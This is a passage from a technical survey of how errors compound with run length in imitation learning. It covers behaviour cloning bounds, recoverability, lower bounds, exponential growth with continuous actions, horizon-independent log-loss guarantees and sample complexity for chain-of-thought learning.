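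For other costs, u stays constant if the expert soon returns to where it would have been without the mistake. Swamy and colleagues give a sufficient condition. If any action followed by h − 1 steps of the expert leads to the same distribution of states as h steps of the expert, the mistake has no further effect after those h steps, so it adds at most about h to the total cost. Ross and colleagues also cover processes in which the return is only partial and the influence of the past fades exponentially under the expert's control. If a wrong action adds at most 1 to the cost of the current step, 0.9 to the next, 0.81 to the one after and so on, the total is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the run. With ε′ = 0.001, the bound is then 1 at T = 100 and 10 at T = 1,000, so it grows linearly.

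At the other extreme, u is of order T when a mistake has a lasting effect on the cost per step, as in CLIFF. It cannot exceed T, and with u = T the second bound becomes T²ε′. In intermediate cases, the total cost a mistake adds grows with T, but more slowly than linearly.

Swamy and colleagues stress that whether u is small can depend on the cost as well as on the expert. A driver who takes a wrong turn may be back on the planned route within minutes. The mistake adds little cost if the cost is time spent off the route, but it may add a lot if the driver misses an appointment and the cost is 1 for every minute afterward.

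### From the expert's states to the learner's

Developers who have only recordings of the expert can measure ε but not ε′. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* connects the two through a bound on how unfamiliar the learner's states can be. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, then ε′ is at most Cε, and

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

When C and u are constant, the growth is linear. In the three-state process, C is infinite because the expert never visits s₂, so only the quadratic term remains. A few recordings of recovery would change that. If 1% of the recorded states were s₂, perhaps because some runs started there, a learner that was always wrong in s₂ would have an ε of at least 0.01, and a held-out test would expose the fault that it misses in the original example.

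The two error rates are easy to confuse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* quotes the T²ε theorem from Ross and colleagues but defines ε on the learner's own states, whereas they define it on the expert's. The printed statement is true, because u never exceeds T, but it gives no guarantee for a policy whose error was measured only on the expert's runs.

The extra cost can also grow linearly when the learner itself recovers, regardless of whether the expert could. Suppose that after each departure the learner rejoins the expert's run within k steps on average. A new departure begins at step t with probability at most ε_t, so the expected number of departures is at most Tε and the extra cost is at most kTε. This bound explains the result for the variant of Kääriäinen's sequence in which one input in ten reveals its label. A wrong label lasted about ten steps in that variant, so the bound is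 10 × 100 × 0.001 = 1, close to the actual 0.9.

In a note to his driving example, Bagnell similarly advises reading T as the effective time horizon, which can mean how long a single mistake can propagate. If the run is much longer than that, only one of the two factors of T in the quadratic bound shrinks, because mistakes can still begin at any step.

For tasks with no fixed end, theorists discount future costs, so that a cost k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a bound for behaviour cloning in this setting that grows with the square of the effective horizon, and gives an example showing that the square is unavoidable in the worst case. The bound measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the learner's average log loss minus the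 expert's. It is proportional to the square root of this divergence, so a learner must reduce the divergence by a factor of 100 to reduce the bound by a factor of 10.

### What the theorem does not state

The theorem gives an upper bound on the cost but does not require the cost to be quadratic. The policies in the table of error positions all have the same ε and T, but their costs range from 0.1 to 10. Knowing ε and T is enough to rule out a cost above 10, but not to determine a policy's actual cost.

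The theorem also doesn't predict how one learner's cost will change as its runs get longer, because T²ε grows quadratically only if ε stays fixed. In the three-state process, a fixed ε means the learner becomes more likely to slip at the first step as T grows. At ε = 0.001, the chance is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200, and the cost rises from 10 to 40. If the chance of slipping stayed at 0.1, the cost at 200 steps would be 20, only double the cost at 100. The learner's ε would fall to 0.0005, since the extra steps are all easy ones in s₁. CLIFF behaves the same way. A constant ε is a more natural assumption when errors are possible at every step, as in Kääriäinen's sequence.

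Under the theorem's assumptions, the total cost never exceeds T, so it cannot grow exponentially, although the chance of a flawless run can shrink exponentially. Exponential growth can occur in problems where the theorem gives no useful bound. For example, a learner that outputs a steering angle hardly ever reproduces the expert's angle exactly, so its 0-1 error is close to 1 and the T²ε bound is weaker than the trivial bound of T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems of this kind in which a small difference between two runs grows by a constant factor per step until it reaches a ceiling.

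*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that the three-state example also leaves open whether every method faces a quadratic limit. Behaviour cloning does well on the example. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a single recorded run of the expert shows the right action in s₀ and in s₁, and a learner that copies both never enters s₂, so its extra cost is zero. A quadratic limit for every method needs a different construction, which Rajaraman and colleagues give in the same paper.

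## Lower bounds that hold for every learning method

Ross and Bagnell's three-state process left open whether quadratic growth is a fault of behaviour cloning or a property of the problem. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that it is a property of the problem for processes with finitely many states.

Their bound replaces ε with the amount of data. Suppose a process has S states and pays a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the learner receives N recorded runs of a deterministic expert. For every learning method there is a process on which the learner's expected loss, meaning the expert's total reward minus its own, is at least of order

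min(T, ST²/N).

"Of order" hides a constant factor that does not depend on S, T or N.

Behaviour cloning attains the same order. If a state occurs with probability p at a given step, all N recordings miss it at that step with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error there, which is at most 4/(9N). Summing over all S states bounds the expected error per step by about 4S/(9N), and by the T²ε theorem the loss is therefore at most of order ST²/N. In the worst case, no other method beats behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor. If the expert acts at random, a learner that reproduces the recorded action frequencies comes within a factor of log N of the lower bound.

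### A process full of rare states

The expression p(1 − p)^N is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), because a much more common state will appear in the recordings and a much rarer one will seldom matter. The hard process therefore contains as many states as possible with exactly this probability.

It has S − 2 rare states, each with probability 1/(N + 1), a common state with the remaining probability, and a bad state b. Every state except b has one correct action at each step, chosen at random in advance, separately for each state and step. The correct action gives a reward of 1, and the next state is drawn afresh from the same probabilities. Any other action gives no reward and leads permanently to b, where the reward is always 0. The expert always acts correctly, so its total reward is T.

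Because the draws are independent, knowing the correct action in a state at step 5 doesn't help predict the correct action in that state at step 6. If the recordings lack a combination of state and step, every method can only guess the action there. The proof computes a method's average loss over all the random draws. For any method, at least one of the resulting processes must produce a loss at least as high as that average.

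One example has N = 999 recordings, T = 100 steps, two actions and ten rare states, so S = 12. Each rare state has probability 0.001, and all the recordings miss it at a given step with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.368. At each step outside b, the learner meets an unrecorded state with probability 10 × 0.001 × 0.368 ≈ 0.0037 and guesses wrong half the time, so ε is about 0.0018. The expected loss would be 0.18 points if each mistake lost only one point, but it is 8.8 points out of 100 because a mistake also forfeits all later rewards. With 200 steps and the same number of recordings, the expected loss is 33 points out of 200, nearly four times as much.

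The formula ST²/N describes this growth but not the size of the loss. In the example, it gives 120, which exceeds the maximum possible loss.

The hard process also changes with N. If the rare states keep their probability of 0.001 while the number of recordings rises to 9,999, the expected loss falls to about 0.001 points. On a new process with rarer states, every method would still have an expected loss of about 0.9 points. The bound therefore does not establish how slowly a learner improves on one fixed task as it gets more data.

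One factor of T arises because the correct action in a state can differ from step to step. If each state had a single correct action for the whole run, a learner that copied the recordings would err only after entering a state absent from them. The probability of that is at most of order S/N, so the expected loss is at most of order ST/N.

### Asking the expert

Methods such as DAgger let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. On the hard process, the learner gains no more information from N such runs than from N recordings of the expert. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, a learner that departs from the expert's advice lands in state b, where it can learn nothing useful for the rest of the run. It also cannot seek out the rare states, because its actions do not affect which of them come up. The learner therefore learns most by following the expert throughout,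 which produces an ordinary recording.

This negative result depends on b having no exit. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, call the process "pathological" because even the expert could not recover there. They then assume that recoverability is at most u. Under this assumption, the best achievable loss with queries is of order uST/N, up to logarithmic factors, which is linear in T for constant u. Without queries, it stays of order ST²/N, even for u = 1.

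A variant of the example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 actions instead of two, and b has an exit that a different action opens at each step. Leaving b takes one step, which earns nothing. The expert would leave at once, so a wrong action loses at most two points if the expert then takes over. But the expert never enters b, so the recordings never show how to leave it. A learner with only recordings loses about 16 points out of 100. A learner that can ask questions could spend a single run in b, learn the exit action for every step, and follow the expert in its other runs. Its expected loss would be below one point.

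Other kinds of extra knowledge may help less. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) considers a learner that knows a set of reward functions containing the true one. Earlier work had shown that this knowledge is enough to learn efficiently from recordings when the task has one step, but the paper shows that it is not enough for two steps, even if the learner can interact with the expert.

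### When the learner knows the dynamics

On the hard process, the learner also does not know where its actions lead. A driving simulator could supply that knowledge, so Rajaraman and colleagues study a learner that knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards. Their method, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings of the expert into two halves. It copies the expert in every state where the first half shows the expert's action. In runs that pass through other states, it chooses actions that should bring the learner to each later state about as often as the expert reached it in the second half.

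The follow-up paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explains the gain. By step t, a run has met an unrecorded state with probability of order St/N. Without the dynamics, the learner may lose a full point at step t in all of those runs, and the sum over t is of order ST²/N. With the dynamics, it only has to estimate how the expert's runs of this kind spread over the states. The sampling error is of order

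√(S/N) · √(St/N) = S√t/N,

and the sum over all steps is of order ST^(3/2)/N. Doubling the length multiplies this by 2.8 instead of 4.

The same paper proves that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible with at least three states. Its clearest example has four states. The process almost always starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 with probability 1/N per step. In state 2 the expert chooses red, which leads to state 3 for the rest of the run, or blue, which leads to state 4. One of these two states gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, but the learner does not know which. The expert's colour can differ from step to step, and for more than a third of the steps, no recording visits state 2 at that step.

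If the missing colours are like coin tosses, the number of reds among t of them varies by about √t rather than t. The learner therefore misjudges how often the expert is in state 3 at step t by about √t/N, and these errors add up to order T^(3/2)/N. If the expert is known to be optimal, it always chooses the colour that pays, so the recorded choices are far more informative. For this process, the paper gives a method whose loss then grows only linearly in T, up to a logarithmic factor. It leaves open whether an optimal expert makes linear growth possible in every process with known dynamics.

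| What the learner has | Worst-case loss, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| N recordings | ST²/N |
| N recordings, constant recoverability | ST²/N |
| N runs with queries | ST²/N |
| N runs with queries, recoverability u | uST/N |
| N recordings and the dynamics | Between T^(3/2)/N and ST^(3/2)/N |

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These rates are all powers of T. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the loss can grow exponentially in T when states and actions are lists of real numbers, such as positions and motor forces. In their setting, a fixed rule f gives the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ).

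Their main theorem applies even to very stable systems. It assumes that if two copies of the system start in different states and receive different actions, the effect of each difference on the distance between the copies shrinks at least as fast as Cρᵗ over t steps, for constants C and ρ < 1. This holds both for the system alone and for the system under the expert's control. The theorem also assumes that the expert is deterministic and that both its policy and the dynamics are smooth.

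The learner has N noiseless recordings, does not know f and cannot experiment. It may train in any way, but it must return a "simple" policy, meaning that the average action is a smooth function of the current state alone, with slope at most L and curvature at most M, and that any noise around this average has the same distribution in every state.

Let δ be the training error, here the typical distance between the learner's and the expert's actions in the expert's states, summed over the run. Simple policies can reach a δ that shrinks as a power of N. Yet every method that returns simple policies has, on some problem in the class, an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

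min(1.05^T · δ, 1/(ML²)).

The factor 1.05^T is about 131 at T = 100 and about 17,000 at T = 200. The second term caps this growth, so the theorem is about how quickly a tiny error becomes a substantial one.

Recoverability does not prevent this. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) extends recoverability to continuous actions by requiring the expert's future cost to change by at most u per unit of change in the action. That condition holds here with a constant u, because disturbances fade once the expert is in control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes this kind of stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. But as in the LOOP process, the learner's own actions keep it away from states where it has learned what to do.

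### Two systems that look the same

A one-dimensional system shows the core of the argument. Let xₜ₊₁ = ±1.05xₜ + aₜ, where the sign is fixed but unknown to the learner, and suppose that an early error has moved the learner slightly away from 0. Close to 0, a smooth policy behaves like a = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on the sign. Choosing k = −1.05 removes the deviation in one step if the sign is positive, but more than doubles its size at every step if the sign is negative. Even with the safest choice, k = 0, the deviation grows by 5% per step.

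This system is unstable even without a learner. The proof needs two dimensions to build a pair of systems that are each stable when left alone. For one setting of its parameters, a sideways deviation in system A would grow by a factor of 1.4 per step if the other coordinate did not pull it back. The recorded expert moves only along that other coordinate, and its actions there cancel the pull. The expert has a separate correction for sideways deviations, but it never deviates, so the correction is not in the recordings. A smooth learner that copies the recorded actions also cancels the pull, but it has not learned the correction that would replace it.

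In system B the corresponding factor is −0.9, and the recordings are identical. A learner that adds its own correction k changes the factor to 1.4 + k in system A and −0.9 + k in system B. The best compromise, k = −0.25, gives 1.15 and −1.15, so the deviation grows by 15% per step in both systems. Taking no action would keep both systems stable, but it would fail to imitate the expert even in the recorded states.

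Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind. As the cloned policy trained, its error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse in rollouts. Over a long run, random actions did better than any of the learned policies because the system damped their effects.

### How learners can escape

Simchowitz and colleagues show that this construction fails if any one of the restrictions on the learner is dropped. In the one-dimensional example, a policy with memory can compare two successive states to work out the sign and cancel the deviation. A policy that alternates between k = −1.05 and k = 1.05 reaches 0 within two steps whatever the sign is. Choosing between those two values at random also works in most runs, though in a few the deviation becomes very large. This randomness depends on the state, as in diffusion policies, which generate robot actions by gradually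 refining random noise. A policy that changes abruptly with distance from 0 can also succeed.

Action chunking is a more practical remedy. The policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without using the states in between. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth whenever the system is stable on its own, because such a system damps errors during each chunk.

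Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if only the expert's control keeps the system stable, every method using only the expert's recordings has a worst-case cost of at least a constant times min(2^T · δ, 1). This minimax bound holds without any restriction on the policy, but it requires a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of T. Under the theorem's condition, 100 steps require about 43 dimensions.

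The remaining remedy is to change the recordings. If the expert data is sufficiently spread out, the upper bound on behaviour cloning's error grows only linearly in T. Zhang and colleagues obtain such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data includes small deviations and their corrections. In one of their simulated locomotion tasks, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds, and the learner did not need to query the expert about its own mistakes.

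### Which conditions hold for tokens

The exponential bounds depend on errors that are small but almost never zero. A chosen token either matches the expert's or does not, and training can make mismatches rare, so error grows at most quadratically in T under Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound. The exception is tokens that represent continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint positions. Simchowitz and colleagues note that rounding these actions to a finite set leaves an error that can grow exponentially.

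A language model's policy is not "simple" in their sense either, because it reads the whole prefix, including the results of its earlier choices, and the randomness of its sampling varies with the prefix. Smoothness has no obvious counterpart for text, since inserting a single *not* can reverse the appropriate continuation. The dynamics are also known when the model only writes, because each token is appended to the prefix, but they are unknown when it operates a website.

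The narrowness of the expert's data carries over best, although people do sometimes write down errors and then correct them.

The bounds for finite state spaces are hard to apply for a different reason. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prefixes of ten tokens, so ST²/N exceeds T for any possible corpus. The theorem then implies only that there is some conceivable expert that every learner would imitate badly. The hard process produces such an expert by making the correct action in one state uninformative about the correct action in any other state. In ordinary text, what follows one prefix is often good evidence about what follows a similar one.

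## Why log loss and shared parameters can remove the penalty for length

A language model can learn about one prefix from another because it applies the same weights at every position. To account for this, Foster and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the number of policies the learner chooses among instead of the number of states. They call the set of these policies the policy class, Π. Their main result is that behaviour cloning with log loss can have an error that depends on |Π| and the number of recorded runs, n, but not on the length of the runs.

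### Treating a whole run as one observation

Let P_π(o) be the probability that policy π produces the run o, a complete sequence of states and actions. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over runs is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))²,

summed over all possible runs. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if they have no run in common. For a one-word output where the expert writes *big* or *large* with probability 0.5 each and the learner with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.01.

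As with text, the policy with the smallest total log loss gives the recorded runs the highest probability, so choosing it is maximum likelihood estimation. The probability of a run also depends on the transitions, but these are the same for every policy, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

The following argument bounds the distance between the chosen policy and the expert π*. For any policy π in the class and a run o from the expert, the average of √(P_π(o)/P_π*(o)) is at most 1 − D²/2, where D² is the distance between the two policies' runs. For n independent runs, the average of the product of these ratios is at most (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The product is at least 1 whenever π gives the n runs at least as high a probability as the expert does, and by Markov's inequality the chance of this is no greater than the product's average. Summing over the class, the chance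 that some policy with D² above 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n gives the runs at least as high a probability as the expert does is at most δ.

If the expert itself belongs to Π, the policy that training selects must do at least as well as the expert on the recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy π̂ therefore satisfies

D²(P_π̂, P_π*) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million policies, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037. The length T does not appear in the bound because each run counts as one observation, however many steps it has.

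### From whole runs to lost reward

Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let ρ be the chance that the learner disagrees with it at least once in a run. We can measure ρ in the learner's own rollouts, or by following the expert and checking what the learner would have done at each state. The average error per step can differ greatly between the two settings. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state process, it was 0.001 in the states the expert visits and 0.1 in the states the learner visits.

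The chance of at least one disagreement, ρ, is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. They pass through the same states as long as they agree, so a run without any disagreement has the same probability in both cases, and ρ is the remaining probability. In the three-state process, it is 0.1 either way. Foster and colleagues call this step perhaps the most critical in their proof, since it replaces the learner's states with the expert's without weakening the bound.

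The rest takes two lines. Let J now stand for expected total reward, and suppose that the total always lies between 0 and R. The learner earns what the expert would have earned unless they disagree, and then it loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rρ. Moreover, a deterministic expert never produces a run that contains a disagreement. For those runs P_π*(o) is 0, so their terms in the Hellinger sum are simply P_π̂(o), which add up to ρ. It follows that ρ ≤ D², and

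J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Rρ ≤ 2R ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Foster and colleagues prove the bound with a larger constant, 8 instead of 2, and with 2|Π| inside the logarithm. In the example with a million policies, the expected loss is at most 0.0037 points at any length if a task gives one point for a correct final answer. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the limit grows linearly instead of quadratically, from 0.37 points for 100 steps to 0.74 for 200.

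### Where the older argument loses a factor of T

The T²ε theorem is still true, but combining it with a standard guarantee for ε gives a worse bound. The standard guarantee is that ε, the average error in the expert's states, is at most of order log|Π|/n. The theorem says the loss is at most RTε, so the loss is at most of order RT log|Π|/n, which is T² log|Π|/n when R = T.

Foster and colleagues note that each of these two steps is tight for some problem. But the two steps are tight for very different problems. A run with any disagreement has between 1 and T disagreements, so ε lies between ρ/T and ρ. The guarantee for ε is tight when disagreements fill rare runs from beginning to end, and the T²ε theorem is tight when each bad run has one disagreement in the expert's states. The table compares these cases for T = R = 100 and ρ = 0.01.

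| Disagreements in the expert's states | ε | Limit from RTε | Limit from Rρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step of 1% of runs | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| At one step of 1% of runs | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The older argument must allow for an ε as large as 0.01 and counts the errors as if each fell in a different run, so it gives 100 instead of 1.

Longer runs do not necessarily reduce ε, even though they contain more recorded actions, because the steps of a run can all repeat the same information. For example, if two candidate policies differ only in runs that start in a rare state, a thousand recorded steps from a run that starts in a common state do not help choose between them.

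In the three-state process, however, ε is ρ/T, so the T²ε bound equals Tρ. If n recordings keep ρ below a fixed limit, the bound grows only linearly in T.

### How much of this depends on log loss

Foster and colleagues also prove that the 0-1 loss gives the same dependence on length for a deterministic expert and a class of deterministic policies that includes it. The argument requires only that the policy agree with each recording from start to finish, and a policy with no errors on the recordings does.

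They add that the 0-1 loss is more fragile when training stops early. If the policy still makes an average of η errors per step on the recordings, the expected loss can be of order RTη, whereas a log loss that is η above its minimum adds only Rη. But the first η is an average over steps and the second is a total for the run, so in the same units the two losses depend on T in the same way. For example, a log loss that is 0.001 above its minimum at each token is 1 above its minimum for an output of 1,000 tokens.

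Log loss has a clearer advantage when the expert chooses at random. If an expert writes *big* 60% of the time and *large* otherwise, always writing *big* minimises the expected 0-1 loss, but a policy must reproduce the expert's proportions to minimise the expected log loss.

### Shared parameters and the scale of rewards

The result requires that Π contain the expert (realizability); otherwise, errors can again depend on length. It also requires that log|Π| not grow with T, which sharing parameters across time steps can achieve.

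If the learner picks a separate rule for each step from a set Π₁, there are |Π₁|^T possible policies. The logarithm of this number is T log|Π₁|, which brings back the factor of T.

| Worst-case order of the loss, deterministic expert | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | log\|Π\|/n | T log\|Π₁\|/n |
| Reward of up to 1 per step | T log\|Π\|/n | T² log\|Π₁\|/n |

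With S states and A actions, log|Π₁| is S log A. The last entry therefore matches, up to a factor of log A, the lower bound of order ST²/N that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for N recordings. The two papers are consistent because the hard process in that proof assigns the correct action separately at every step.

A network with continuous weights can represent infinitely many policies. For simple linear policies with d parameters, Foster and colleagues replace log|Π| with a quantity of order d log(Tn), which grows only logarithmically with the length T. For richer classes that can't be described by a fixed number of parameters, the dependence on T can be stronger.

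The bound can be very large for neural networks. A small network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^(16,000,000) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 million. The limit on ρ falls below 1 only with more than 22 million recorded runs. Networks often learn from far fewer, so for them the theorem gives little information about the size of the error, though it does remove one reason to expect the error to grow with length.

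Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training models to imitate two experts, one controlling a simulated walking figure and the other playing the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1. The gap between the imitator's reward and the expert's hardly changed with length for the walker and fell slightly for Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contained more varied data. The gap did grow with length on a bracket-completion task for language models, and the researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of the expert's task.

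The theorem does not guarantee the walker's result. The walker's actions are continuous, and the learner almost never reproduces the expert's exact joint forces, so D² is 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that other systems with continuous actions can behave much worse.

### Experts who choose at random

With a random expert, even a perfect imitator will often disagree with the expert's actual choice, so ρ is no longer useful. A simpler argument still works. The expected total reward of two policies can differ by at most R times the total variation distance between their runs, and this distance is at most D. The loss is then at most

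R √(2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n).

In the example with a million policies, this is 0.061 for R = 1, compared with 0.0037 for a deterministic expert. It still doesn't depend on length, but halving the loss now takes four times as many runs.

Foster and colleagues tighten this bound by replacing R with σ and adding a smaller term of order log|Π|/n, up to a logarithm. σ² is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared effect of the expert's random choice on the expected total reward. It never exceeds the variance of the expert's total reward. For a deterministic expert it is 0, which restores the faster rate.

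When each step can earn a point, σ can be of order T. The loss is then of order T/√n, so keeping it below a fixed number of points requires a number of runs proportional to T². A second lower bound in the same paper shows that no method can avoid this. Suppose the expert starts by choosing between two branches, taking the first with a probability slightly above or below one half, and stays on the chosen branch for the rest of the run. One branch gives a point per step and the other gives none, but the learner doesn't know which, so it is safest to match the expert's proportions. An estimate of those proportions from 10,000 runs is typically off by about 0.005, so the learner can lose half a point over 100 steps and a full point over 200. Reducing the loss over 200 steps to half a point takes 40,000 runs.

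If the expert instead picked a branch afresh at every step, each run of 100 steps would contain 100 such choices. The typical error would be 0.0005, and the learner would lose 0.05 points over 100 steps and 0.07 over 200. Doubling the number of runs would then offset doubling the length. More generally, the amount of data needed grows linearly with T if no single action raises or lowers the expected future reward by more than a constant.

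Text resembles the random case, because people continue the same prefix in different ways. But a score for a whole output, such as one point for a correct answer, has R = 1, so the quadratic requirement does not apply.

### Why asking the expert brings no general gain

The classical reason for using DAgger and other methods that query the expert was that they reduce the growth of error with length from quadratic to linear when mistakes are easy to repair. Behaviour cloning with log loss already achieves linear growth for a deterministic expert if the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

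Interaction cannot improve on this in general, because Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order T/n also applies to learners that can question the expert. Their proof uses two states and two candidate experts. Each run starts in a rare state with probability 1/(56n) and otherwise in a common one, and stays where it started. The experts differ only in the rare state. With probability about 98%, none of the n runs starts there, and the learner cannot steer towards it, so questioning the expert is no more informative than watching recordings. A learner that guesses wrong about the rare state loses a point at every step of a run that starts there, which gives the bound its factor of T. Recoverability is 1 here, because an expert who took over would act correctly at once.

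This result concerns the worst case over all policy classes, and interaction can still help with some classes. For example, when each step has its own rule, DAgger's bound is of order uT log|Π₁|/n, where u is the recoverability, while the bound for behaviour cloning is of order T² log|Π₁|/n.

Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to length. In one of the paper's examples, which has only two steps, the expert's first action is random in a very complicated way, but a simple second action repairs any mistake. A learner with only recordings of the expert needs very many of them to imitate the first action, while a learner that can ask the expert questions quickly learns the repair. In another example, a learner can identify the true expert by visiting a state that the expert never visits. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few runs, but DAgger does not look for such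 states.

Earlier experiments in which DAgger outperformed behaviour cloning typically used losses other than log loss and did not test the effect of changing the loss, so they do not show whether that advantage would remain under log loss.

### What a per-token log loss guarantees

The bounds so far depend on the number of training runs. A developer is more likely to know a model's log loss on held-out text, which also limits how far the model's own outputs can differ from the expert's.

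The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's distribution over sequences and the model's is the average of ln(P_π*(y)/P_π(y)) for sequences y from the expert. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the logarithm turns the ratio into a sum:

KL(P_π*‖P_π) = Σₜ E[ln π*(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − ln π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

Each term is the model's average log loss at position t minus the expert's, which equals the average KL divergence between their next-token distributions. If this excess averages κ per token, the KL divergence between their distributions over whole sequences of T tokens is Tκ.

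Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). For any score between 0 and 1, the model's average and the expert's can therefore differ by at most

√(Tκ/2).

The excess κ is measured only on the expert's prefixes, but the bound applies to text the model writes from its own prefixes. For a fixed κ, the bound grows with the square root of the length.

Suppose the expert chooses between *big* and *large* with equal probability at each of T places in a text, and the model gives *big* a probability of 0.6 every time. The excess log loss is 0.0204 per choice. The last column of the table gives the largest possible difference between the expert's and the model's average scores, for any scoring rule with values between 0 and 1.

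| Choices, T | KL divergence | Pinsker's bound | Largest actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 1 (no information) | 0.69 |

For ten choices, the score that differs most between the expert and the model gives a point to texts with at least six uses of *big*. The expert's texts get the point 38% of the time and the model's 63%. The model's probabilities are equally wrong at every place, so nothing has compounded. A longer text only makes small differences easier to detect, and a score that ignores the choice of adjective would show no difference.

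If the expert is deterministic, its own log loss is 0 and the guarantee improves. By Jensen's inequality, the model's chance of reproducing the expert's output exactly is at least e^(−Tκ). At T = 100 and κ = 0.001, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 0.095, while Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in score only to 0.22.

For ordinary text, κ is hard to measure because a held-out log loss of, say, 2 per token combines the model's excess loss with the unpredictability of the writers, which nobody knows exactly. The bound is also uninformative unless the excess is very small. At 1,000 tokens, an excess of 0.002 per token is already too large.

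### Looking at a limited window

Most tests of a text examine only part of it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies tests that are given a prefix from a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it rejects the model's continuation and how often it rejects the real one, averaged over all positions in the document. The KL argument bounds this advantage by √(kκ/2), where the window length k replaces the full length T.

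Their main theorem concerns what training achieves for recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. If some test has an advantage of α over a trained model, then making the continuations that the test flags less likely lowers the model's average log loss per token by at least α²/(4k). A slightly larger network can compute both the original model and this correction.

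The training procedure therefore finds the network with the lowest log loss at one size, then at a slightly larger size, and stops when the improvement is below α²/(4k). No test up to the chosen size can then have an advantage above α, because such a test would have allowed a larger improvement. For α = 0.1 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.00025 per token. The required network size grows polynomially with k, 1/α and the size of the test, but not with the length of the document.

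Cao and Vempala present this as an answer to the problem of accumulating errors, but it is only a partial one because the test starts each window from genuine text. In the test, errors can build up over only k tokens, whereas a model may already have written thousands.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible log loss, which may be computationally infeasible. Cao and Vempala illustrate the difficulty with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily generate such documents by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that generates text from left to right has to factor the number. It will fail when the number is large enough, even though the next-token probabilities are well defined.

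### Learning from full traces or from final answers

A model that solves a problem in steps writes intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before its answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples a learner needs when it sees every token, and when it sees only the final answers. The expert is a fixed deterministic rule that produces T tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner knows a class of rules that contains the expert.

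If the class is finite, learning from traces and learning from final answers alone both have bounds that do not depend on T. Running each rule for T steps produces at most as many input-output functions as there are rules, so a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the class size is enough. Traces can still make the computation much easier, because finding a rule that fits the data may be intractable when the data contain only final answers.

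The two kinds of data differ more for infinite classes. For rules with binary outputs, the usual measure of a class's size is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning from final answers can require a number of examples proportional to dT. With d = 10 and T = 1,000, there is a class for which any method that learns from fewer than 5,000 final answers will, for some rule in the class, probably be wrong on at least a quarter of prompts.

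With full traces, order d log T examples are enough. A set of m traces contains mT prefixes, and whether a rule reproduces the traces depends only on its outputs at those prefixes. A class of VC dimension d can produce roughly (mT)^d different patterns of outputs there, whose logarithm is about d log(mT). This argument assumes the same rule is used at every step. If each step has its own rule, the number of examples needed is again proportional to T.

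Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining logarithm by proving that the number of traces need not depend on T, although their bound contains another factor that can be exponential in d. They also showed that when the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. The setting with one correct answer per question best suits yes-or-no questions, but they point out that a theorem may have several valid proofs.

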